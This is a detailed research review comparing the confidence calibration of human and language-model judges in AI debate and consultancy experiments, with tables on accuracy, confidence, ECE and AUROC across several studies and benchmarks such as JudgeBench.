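Each debater stated its confidence before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always read one more speech for its own side than for the other. This may help explain the rise in confidence, but it doesn't justify it, because a well-calibrated debater would allow for the unseen speech. Differences in strength between models don't fully explain the rise, because average confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves. Even when they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly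 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

They could not reliably compare these figures with actual results because their AI judges often disagreed with one another, and individual judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Asking debaters to consider the other side did help, as it had with the students in the experiments of Brenner and colleagues. When debaters were asked to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might win themselves, their confidence rose by only about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

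## Does the contrast between humans and models hold in 2026?

The contrast holds only in part. In the 2024 trials, people were underconfident after debates and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues asked people and eight language models for a verdict and a confidence rating before and after a debate, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. This time people were overconfident after debates, and more so after consultancy, while the average confidence of five commercial models was within six points of their accuracy. But those models knew most of the answers beforehand. When the team assigned them a false belief, they got most verdicts wrong and still reported average confidence between 75 and 88.

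### The questions and the judges

The team wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 subtopics of ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and quantum computers. Each topic also had a general claim and its denial. For supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether people have built any that can reliably fly faster than sound. One specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or instead funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. The team hid no text from the judges, so the questions were hard only for someone who didn't know the subject.

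Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the debaters. In the supersonic debate, the debater for the true statement cited a 1973 ban and said Concorde entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't work yet. The team had told each debater to argue from the general claim behind its statement, so the opponent had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. A debater free to choose its own argument might have defended the false statement better.

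About 690 people took part online, and the team kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person chose between the two general claims, then between the two specific statements, and rated their confidence in the specific choice from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, they chose and rated again. Some then discussed the debate in a chat room, either with other people or with two models.

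### People became more confident under both protocols

| What people did | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63.5 | 71.1 |

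If we read the confidence ratings as probabilities, people who questioned a consultant went from 6 points of overconfidence to 25. The other three groups had all followed the same debate procedure up to this point, so we can combine them. Among these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% and confidence from 59.2 to 68.1. Debate therefore left their overconfidence almost unchanged, at about ten points.

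Final accuracy in the first two groups differs by nine points, which chance could explain in groups of this size. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The way people changed their minds is better evidence. In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

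Overconfidence was concentrated among people who had started with a false general belief. Their confidence averaged 74.4 after consultancy, with an accuracy of 34.4%, and 69.6 in the first debate group, with an accuracy of 44.4%. People who had started with a true general belief were slightly underconfident after the debate, with an average confidence of 66.2 and an accuracy of 70.2%. Each subgroup had 32 to 48 people, so this last gap of 4 points may be due to chance, but the gaps of 40 and 25 points are too large for that.

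### Was it the consultant or the conversation?

The 16-point rise in confidence after consultancy could have come from either the protocol or the interaction. People in the consultancy condition could question the consultant in a live session, while people in the debate condition read a finished text in a survey. A person who asks a question and gets a fluent answer may feel more certain than someone who only reads.

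The chat room results make this explanation plausible, because conversation alone can apparently raise confidence without improving judgment. When people discussed a debate with one another, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Other experiments suggest that hearing only one side matters too. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in people's confidence between interactive and static debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy. They were overconfident in both, but much less well calibrated after consultancy. To separate the effect of hearing one side from the effect of asking questions, a single experiment would need to add a consultancy that people only read, or a debate in which they can ask questions.

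### Filtering and weighting people's verdicts

After a debate, the verdicts in which people were most confident were more accurate than their verdicts overall. At a confidence threshold of 85, about 60 verdicts remained, of which 45 were right (95% interval: 63% to 84%). Verdicts below that threshold were right about 56% of the time. Higher confidence thus went with higher accuracy, but raising the threshold from 75 to 85 added only one percentage point of accuracy.

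This may not hold for other groups of people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that human judges' confidence did not track their accuracy, and that the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker. The team sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 45 groups (62.5%), and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47 (65.3%). The weighted vote also led by two groups when the team applied both rules to the answers people gave before the debate.

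### Models without an assigned belief

The team first asked the models to judge without assigning them any belief. The commercial models judged nearly every debate twice, once in each order, which gave 190 to 198 verdicts per model.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 87.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9 | +0.9 |
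| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 95.4 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.8 | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 84.7 | +5.7 |
| People (first debate group) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 67.9 | +10.3 |

All five models had a smaller average gap than people did. Reading the debate raised people's confidence by almost ten points, while it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.4 points and changed the other models' by less than one point.

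Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that also judged consultancies. Its accuracy there fell from 84.4% to 76.6% and its confidence from 85.1 to 81.5, leaving confidence 4.9 points above accuracy, about the same gap as after debate. It did not show the clear advantage in debate over consultancy that GPT-4-Turbo had shown in 2024. The team's explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. GPT-4-Turbo had not seen the stories and started near chance, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of these facts.

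### Why these averages are not a calibration curve

The table gives only averages for each judge, so overconfidence on some verdicts can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 had given half of its verdicts a confidence of 95 and been right on 75% of them, and had given the other half a confidence of 74.4 and been right on 82.8%. Its averages would match the table, but its ECE would be 14.2 points and its more confident verdicts would be less accurate.

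The ECE can't be lower than the average gap, so people's ECE was at least ten points in the first debate group. The models' ECE was not necessarily lower. In Dai and Wang's tests, for example, GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers the same rating and was ten points overconfident in those answers.

The test was also much easier for the models. They chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, while people did no better than chance. Psychologists have long known that people tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same effect in models. The models it tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. A fair comparison would test people and models on questions that each group gets right equally often.

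Gemini 3 Flash gave only 8 wrong verdicts out of 198, so the quality of the answer key also matters. The team wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no subject expert checked them. If the key were wrong on two subtopics and the model contradicted it in both orders, half of the apparent errors would be correct verdicts.

### What does a rating of 68 mean?

The comparison also treats the ratings as probabilities, although the team did not ask for probabilities. Someone who had no idea which of two statements to choose would enter 50 if asked for a probability, but might enter 0 if asked how certain they felt.

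At least some people used the scale in the second way. One group, with false general beliefs, averaged 48.5 before reading a debate, so some of its members must have entered less than 50. Anyone who meant such a number as a probability would have chosen the other statement.

If a rating of 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, a rating of r corresponds to a probability of 50 + r/2. This conversion raises the average confidence of people in the first debate group to 84%, which makes them overconfident by 26 points instead of 10. After consultancy, people are overconfident by 38 points. GPT-5.2 goes from underconfident by 3 points to overconfident by 3, and Claude Sonnet 4's overconfidence rises from 6 points to 13. People still have the largest average gap, but whether GPT-5.2 is overconfident depends on how we read the scale.

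### The small open models

The team also tested three small models with openly available weights, and these were overconfident, like the model judges of 2024. Without an assigned belief, Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% accuracy to 47.5% after reading the debates. Its average confidence stayed between 93.5 and 99.9 in every condition, so after reading the debates it was overconfident by at least 46 points.

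Much of the fall came from position bias. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar difference, 83.3% against 42.4%. Both models favoured the first argument, Gemma with almost complete confidence. The team also tested Claude Sonnet 4 for this effect, using assigned beliefs, and found no significant preference for either position.

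In another condition, the team altered Gemma's internal activity to resemble that of a persona likely to know the subject, such as an astronomer. Debate then reduced its accuracy from 61.5% to 28.4%, while its confidence rose from 93.8 to 94.3. This model's confidence appears to give no indication of whether the debate has misled it.

### Models given a false belief

The commercial models were right so often at the start that the team needed another way to test how they judge when they start from a wrong belief. The team wrote a general belief into each model judge's instructions, true for half of the judges and false for the other half, and told the judge to respond authentically from that perspective. Each one then judged the same debates.

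| Judge | True belief: accuracy | True belief: confidence | False belief: accuracy | False belief: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 80.3 | 5.6% | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95.9 | 7.6% | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94.2 | 20.2% | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 87.6 | 26.8% | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.4% | 82.2 | 8.1% | 79.9 |

Replacing a true belief with a false one lowered accuracy after debate by 68 to 94 points but lowered confidence by only 2 to 9. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected more of its errors than most models. Its accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, and its confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8. The gap between its confidence and accuracy narrowed but was still almost 68 points. Confidence fell by 1 to 8 points in all five models with either belief, whether accuracy rose or fell, so a drop in confidence doesn't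 show that a model has detected a mistake.

These figures don't measure how overconfident the models would be in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to base the verdict only on the assigned belief and the arguments, and to ignore their general knowledge. The instructions also allowed a model to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that gave the first instruction more weight than the second would answer wrongly and report the confidence of someone who held the belief, whatever it would have answered otherwise. The team acknowledges that this conflict may explain some of the results.

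The experiment is more informative about a judge working from a mistaken premise, such as an error in its grading instructions. A user would probably get little warning of the mistake from the judge's confidence.

Debate and consultancy had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. After debate, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its initial belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true. After consultancy, it rose from 11% to 21% when the initial belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true. The model seems to have deferred to the consultant, who was as likely to be right as wrong, and this moved its accuracy towards chance in both cases.

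A difference between the prompts may have contributed. The debate prompt repeated the model's own earlier answer and told the model to take it into account, while the consultancy prompt mentioned only the assigned belief. This can't be the whole explanation, because debate also moved judges on panels towards their assigned belief, even though their prompts didn't repeat the earlier answer.

### Confidence that follows the belief

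The panels provide the clearest evidence of what the models' confidence reflects. Each panel had three or seven judges, and either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five commercial models with different demographic personas.

After the debate, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges with a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for judges with a false belief. At 0.10, a wrong verdict gets higher confidence than a correct one in about nine pairs out of ten. Raising the confidence threshold for such a judge would discard the correct verdicts first and make the remaining ones less accurate.

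A regression explains the reversal. Agreement with the assigned belief added 10.0 points to a verdict's confidence, and being correct added 3.5. When the belief is true, a correct verdict gets both increases, so its confidence should be about 13.5 points higher than a wrong one's. When the belief is false, a correct verdict gets only the 3.5 points and a wrong one gets the 10.0, so the correct verdict's confidence should be 6.5 points lower. The first group's high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that those judges could detect their own errors, because their confidence mostly reflected whether a verdict agreed with a belief that happened to be true.

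### What deliberation did to confidence

Debate lowered the panels' average confidence by 3.3 to 4.7 points. The judges then discussed the case for three rounds, and where the team measured confidence again, it had risen by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Nearly all of this increase came from judges with a false belief. Discussion also removed most of the information in the confidence ratings. After discussion, AUROC over all judges was 0.44 and 0.48 in panels of Claude Sonnet 4 alone, which is no better than chance, and 0.59 and 0.61 in mixed panels.

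One reason is that judges tended to join the majority. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Minority judges with a true belief were more confident than those with a false one (81.5 vs. 78.7), yet they changed their answer more often (29.3% vs. 21.1%). The difference in how often they changed was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but there is no sign that higher confidence helped correct minority judges keep their answers.

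Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of similar Claude Sonnet 4 judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so either could be responsible for the difference.

Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, a net loss of 19 correct decisions. The scoring rule could explain much of this decline, because it counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and about 16 of the 386 panels never did.

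Weighting votes by confidence helped these panels mainly when the majority held the false belief. With seven judges, it raised accuracy in such panels from 20.7% under a simple majority vote to 42.9%. When the majority held the true belief, weighting lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 81.3%. Overall, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 62.1%, but a user who doesn't know which belief is true can't tell whether weighting will help or harm a particular panel.

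### People and models in the same room

The closest comparison came from chat rooms in which one person and two models discussed a debate, with one model given the true belief and the other the false one. People who started with a false general belief improved from 33.3% accuracy to 39.6% after the debate and 41.7% after the discussion. Models with a false belief improved from 22.1% to 32.6% after the debate, then fell to 24.4% after the discussion.

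The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, so those with a false belief ended about 60 points overconfident. People with a false belief ended with confidence of 73.2, which made them 31 points overconfident. Across all the people in the rooms, confidence rose with accuracy, as the team describes, but by about twice as much (12.7 points against 6.7), so their overconfidence grew from 13 points to 19.

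## How well calibrated are human judges?

People were underconfident after debates in Khan and colleagues' study but overconfident in the experiments of October 2026. The later debates were much harder, with people right in 59% of them compared with 88% of the earlier ones. This may explain the contrast, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If this hard-easy effect applies to judges, the human calibration that model judges are compared with depends on which questions the experimenter picks.

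### The hard-easy effect

In the usual experiment, people answer questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise typical results. People were right about 60% of the time when they reported 70% confidence, and 75% of the time when they reported 90%. When they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on those answers.

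In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

Part of this effect is regression to the mean. People have only a rough sense of how hard a test is, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy. Suppose they are right 55% of the time on a hard test and 95% on an easy one, while their confidence rises only from 65% to 85%. Accuracy and confidence both average 75%, so there is no overall bias, yet people are overconfident by ten points on the hard test and underconfident by ten on the easy one.

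*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes two more ways the effect can arise without any bias in thinking. The first is luck. If someone has a 75% chance of getting each question right and always reports 75%, they will look overconfident on a test where they score 70% and underconfident on one where they score 80%. The second is the limited scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Suppose people sense their chances correctly but report 10 points too high on a fifth of the questions and 10 points too low on another fifth. When they are guessing, they can't report less than 50%, so only the upward errors remain and their average confidence is 52%. When they know every answer, they can't report more than 100%, so only the downward errors remain and their average is 98%.

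Such slips also tilt the calibration curve, because answers given at 100% confidence are right less than 100% of the time, and answers given at 50% are right more than 50% of the time. A curve that shows overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom may therefore reflect careless use of the scale.

Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. People who are asked whether New York is farther north than Rome may say yes because New York has colder winters. Colder places are usually farther north, but Rome is farther north than New York. Quiz writers like such questions, and a test full of them makes people look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 groups of people who had answered questions chosen by experimenters with 35 groups whose questions were sampled at random, for example from all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% in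 both. Accuracy was 64% on the chosen questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine percentage points and one point, respectively.

Random sampling did not remove the hard-easy effect. In 17 of Juslin and colleagues' own groups, overconfidence rose by about six points for each ten-point drop in accuracy. Correcting for luck and for the ends of the scale reduced this to two points, which was not statistically significant. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up, but most of the effect on questions of this kind seems to come from measurement.

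### Judges with a score to maximise

In the debate experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges had good reasons to report honest probabilities. They competed on a leaderboard for the best logarithmic score, and they learned the right answer after every session, so they could correct their habits. The experts whose arguments they judged were either people or GPT-4.

| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE of final verdicts |
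|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were best calibrated when people debated. Small samples inflate ECE, but this explains little of the difference. If calibrated judges spread their verdicts evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100%, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06 with 154 sessions and 0.07 with 96 sessions.

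The calibration curves show that judges were overconfident in every condition when they reported 90% to 100% confidence. At lower confidence levels, they tended to be underconfident when people debated and overconfident when a person acted as consultant. Careless use of the scale could produce the mix of underconfidence and overconfidence seen in debate, but not overconfidence at every level.

These curves include the probabilities judges gave at every turn, not just their final ones, to put more data in each bin. This makes calibration look better where judges were often undecided. Debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest ECE on this measure, apparently because many of the probabilities were between 50% and 60%.

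In debates between people, final verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, so judges were overconfident by at least seven points at that level. When a person acted as consultant, judges scored −1.24 on average. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.20 of that, so they scored −1.04 at best without it, while a judge who reports 50% every time and stops at once scores −1. Yet their verdicts were right 74% of the time, and reporting 74% on every verdict would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. In debates between people, judges scored about −0.76 at best without the penalty, but would have scored −0.63 by always reporting 84%, their accuracy there. Nobody could have known these percentages in advance, but a few confident errors evidently cancelled what the judges gained by varying their confidence.

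The conditions weren't perfectly matched. The team added consultancy and the GPT-4 experts only in the last months of the experiment, and the participants changed over time.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who already had opinions on the topic, unlike people judging a story they haven't read. From 650 candidates, the experimenters chose 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 with sceptical views to judge claims about the disease that experts had checked. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and each protocol had 448 sessions. The experimenters also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so those results don't measure people's calibration.

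| Protocol | Judges' views | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. Consultancy harmed judges with mainstream views because they often followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant argued against their initial answer, they switched in 78% of sessions if that answer was wrong and 61% if it was right. The figures for sceptical judges were 72% and 39%, so they were better at telling when to switch. The evidence that the effect of protocol depended on prior belief was weak (p = 0.13) in an analysis that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person, so chance may explain part of the difference between the groups.

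Consultancy also raised confidence in wrong answers. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by an average of 20.0 after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. The paper reports these figures as percentages, but they are most likely points on the 0 to 100 scale judges used to rate their confidence. Each average covers fewer than 50 sessions. Debate was more useful for sceptical judges who were right throughout, raising their confidence by 16.7, compared with 10.4 after consultancy.

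Subtracting the uncertainty term from the judges' Brier scores removes the direct effect of accuracy. The remainder (lower is better) fell from 0.039 to 0.021 after debate and rose from 0.029 to 0.095 after consultancy. Consultancy therefore mostly worsened the judges' confidence ratings, not their accuracy. However, some judges gave initial ratings of 40 or less, so they may not have meant these ratings as probabilities.

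### Checking a single model's answer

The consultants in these experiments were wrong half of the time. In ordinary use a model is right more often, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation by having 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model had answered 75% of the questions correctly beforehand. The probability people gave to its answer typically rose from 53% to 81%, and their final answers were right 71% of the time, less often than the model alone.

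Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). The model was usually right, so their worse scores may reflect too little confidence in correct answers rather than greater overconfidence.

The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, which also appears in a shorter version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability, revised it after seeing GPT-4's answer, and revised it again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller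 than when it was right. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as the model's 75%.

Participants' notes suggest that their confidence in the model's wrong answers rose because many of them took finding no contradiction as support for the model. That is reasonable up to a point. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and participants find a contradiction for 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Finding none should raise their confidence from 75% to 78%, and finding one should lower it to 43%. Across all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to 71% on average. Participants' confidence rose instead, so they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing. However, the model was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the available sources may have been unusually misleading on those.

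Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these didn't help. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People's confidence in a model's answer may also be a worse guide to whether the answer is right than the model's own confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the two. When people read the models' usual explanations, their ECE was between 0.165 and 0.291 across three sets of answers, while the models' was between 0.104 and 0.154. People's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. When the explanations were worded to match the model's confidence, people's AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Some of their poor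 calibration therefore came from explanations that didn't convey the model's uncertainty.

### People and models on ordinary questions

People were less overconfident than models of similar accuracy in an experiment without debaters or consultants. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and five models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems. People were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and reported 70% confidence on average, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models' overconfidence ranged from 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5.

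When people were certain, only 81% of their answers were right, so they were wrong just as often as the better models. They gave a confidence of 50% for nearly 35% of their answers and got 54% of those right, which made them slightly underconfident at that level. As confidence fell, people became less overconfident while GPT-4o and o1 became more so, because each ten-point drop in confidence came with a drop in accuracy of about five points for people and about 25 for the two models.

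People lost some of this advantage when they saw a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by about six or seven points, but their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. A human judge who consults a model may therefore be a worse standard for calibration than one who works alone.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found that models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, and later models may do better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* measured how 11 models' confidence responded to difficulty, using a task whose true probabilities are known from official life tables. Each model was told a person's sex and an age they had reached, guessed their age at death, and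 gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grew as the task became harder, on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty and 0 means that it falls as much as the true probability does. Models without special training in reasoning averaged 0.73 and reasoning models 0.17, although their guesses were almost equally good. Luck can't produce this effect, because difficulty comes from the life tables and not from the models' own scores. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether reasoning models now respond to difficulty as well as people do.

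### When are people underconfident?

Whether human judges are underconfident depends heavily on how hard the task is. They were underconfident in the debates of Khan and colleagues, where they were right 88% of the time, and at some confidence levels in the debates of Michael and colleagues, where they were right 84% of the time. They were overconfident on average wherever their accuracy was 70% or lower, as in the Covid-19 debates and the experiments of October 2026.

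The effect of the protocol is harder to isolate, because people are usually less accurate after consultancy than after debate, and lower accuracy tends to come with overconfidence. When Michael and colleagues used arguments from GPT-4, accuracy and ECE were both nearly equal under the two protocols. The Covid-19 experiment is better evidence that consultancy itself does harm, because judges' Brier scores worsened while their accuracy barely changed.

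Training can quickly improve calibration, but the benefit may not carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Khan and colleagues' judges spent one or two hours on a calibration game, which could have made a real difference, though nobody tested the same judges without it. Michael and colleagues' judges received feedback after every session but were still overconfident when their confidence was above 90%.

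There is less evidence about incentives. Michael and colleagues rewarded honest probabilities with a place on a leaderboard, but had no comparison group without that reward. Recchia and colleagues told half of the participants in their first experiment about a possible £6 bonus and found no effect on accuracy or calibration. However, the bonus depended on whether a model could improve by imitating a participant's questions, not on the probabilities the participant gave. The people who bet money on answers they were certain of were wrong on a fifth of those answers, which suggests that paying for accuracy would not be enough to remove overconfidence at the highest confidence levels.

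## Are current model judges overconfident, and why?

In ordinary judging tasks, without debaters or consultants, model judges are most overconfident on cases they cannot settle. Judges tested in 2025 mostly reported about 90% confidence on a benchmark where many were right only half the time. The strongest judges of 2026 get nearly all of that benchmark right and are close to calibrated on their most confident verdicts there. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 96% confidence on another task where it was right 56% of the time. Researchers have proposed several causes, and experiments support some much better than others.

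### Fourteen judges on a hard benchmark

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error, so the models were judging correctness rather than preference. The researchers measured confidence by the number each model stated, by the share of ten runs that agreed, and, for some models, by token probabilities. The table gives accuracy with stated confidence, and ECE in percentage points.

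| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | not reported |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 18.5 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

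These judges differ much more in accuracy than in confidence, so how overconfident a judge is depends mostly on how often it is wrong. If a judge is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). For 13 of the 14 models, that sum is between 82% and 95%, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%.

Repeating the question made calibration worse for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their average confidence over ten runs works out to 97% to 99%, so the runs almost always agreed. This may be because the prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, which left little written reasoning that could vary between runs and change the verdict. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and its ECE fell from 12.1 to 7.2. At least part of that gain came from majority voting, which raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 85.4%.

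Some of the overconfidence measured in the weakest models may come from the scoring. A judge that picked at random would be right about half the time, so a score of 20% suggests that the scoring counted failed or inconsistent outputs as wrong verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports 71.7% for GPT-4.1 on what appear to be the same 350 pairs, nearly nine points higher.

### What the TH-Score measures

Tian and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score. It uses only verdicts with confidence within ten points of either end of the scale:

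TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage,

where accuracy is the accuracy of those verdicts and percentage is their share of all verdicts. A judge choosing between two answers should never have less than 50% confidence in its choice, so in practice the score covers verdicts at 90% or more. GPT-4.1 gave 38% of its verdicts in that range, and 83% of those were correct. Llama 3.3 70B gave 43%, and only 54% of those were correct.

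The score is useful for someone who wants to keep only the most confident verdicts, because it rises with both the number of those verdicts and their accuracy. It does not measure calibration. A judge that reports 80% on every verdict and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores zero, since none of its verdicts reach 90%. If it reported 95% instead, with the same accuracy, it would score 35. The score also stays positive as long as more than half of the confident verdicts are correct, so Llama 3.3 70B gets a positive score despite being overconfident by at least 36 points on those verdicts.

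The cut-off also matters, since 1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts fall within 5 points of the end of the scale and 74% fall within 15 points. The published scores are about half what the formula gives, and two of the paper's tables assign some scores to different models, so the underlying accuracies and shares are more reliable.

### Stated, sampled and internal confidence

Radharapu and colleagues compared three sources of confidence in eight judges that reason in writing before they give a verdict. Besides stated numbers and the majority's share of ten runs, they used a probe, a linear formula that predicts from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is correct. They fitted the probes on other data and then tested them on JudgeBench, with these values of ECE:

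| Judge | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Llama 8B, trained to judge | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, trained to judge | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, trained to judge | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.131 | 0.284 | 0.077 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |

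The confidence that judges stated was generally too high. Confidence estimated from repeated runs was too high for the Llama judges but too low for the Qwen and gpt-oss judges, so a high expected calibration error (ECE) from repeated runs does not by itself show overconfidence.

The probes reduced ECE on JudgeBench mainly by lowering confidence to a more realistic level, and were hardly better than stated confidence at picking out wrong verdicts. Among the seven judges with AUROC figures, stated confidence scored between 0.47 and 0.69 on JudgeBench and the probes between 0.52 and 0.71, with a difference of at most 0.06 for any one judge. The probes' lower ECE is therefore little evidence that the judges have an accurate internal sense of their reliability and fail to report it. On the easier RewardBench, lowering confidence made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.067 to 0.192 for the probes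 compared with 0.007 to 0.078 for stated confidence.

### Stronger judges, and a task they cannot check

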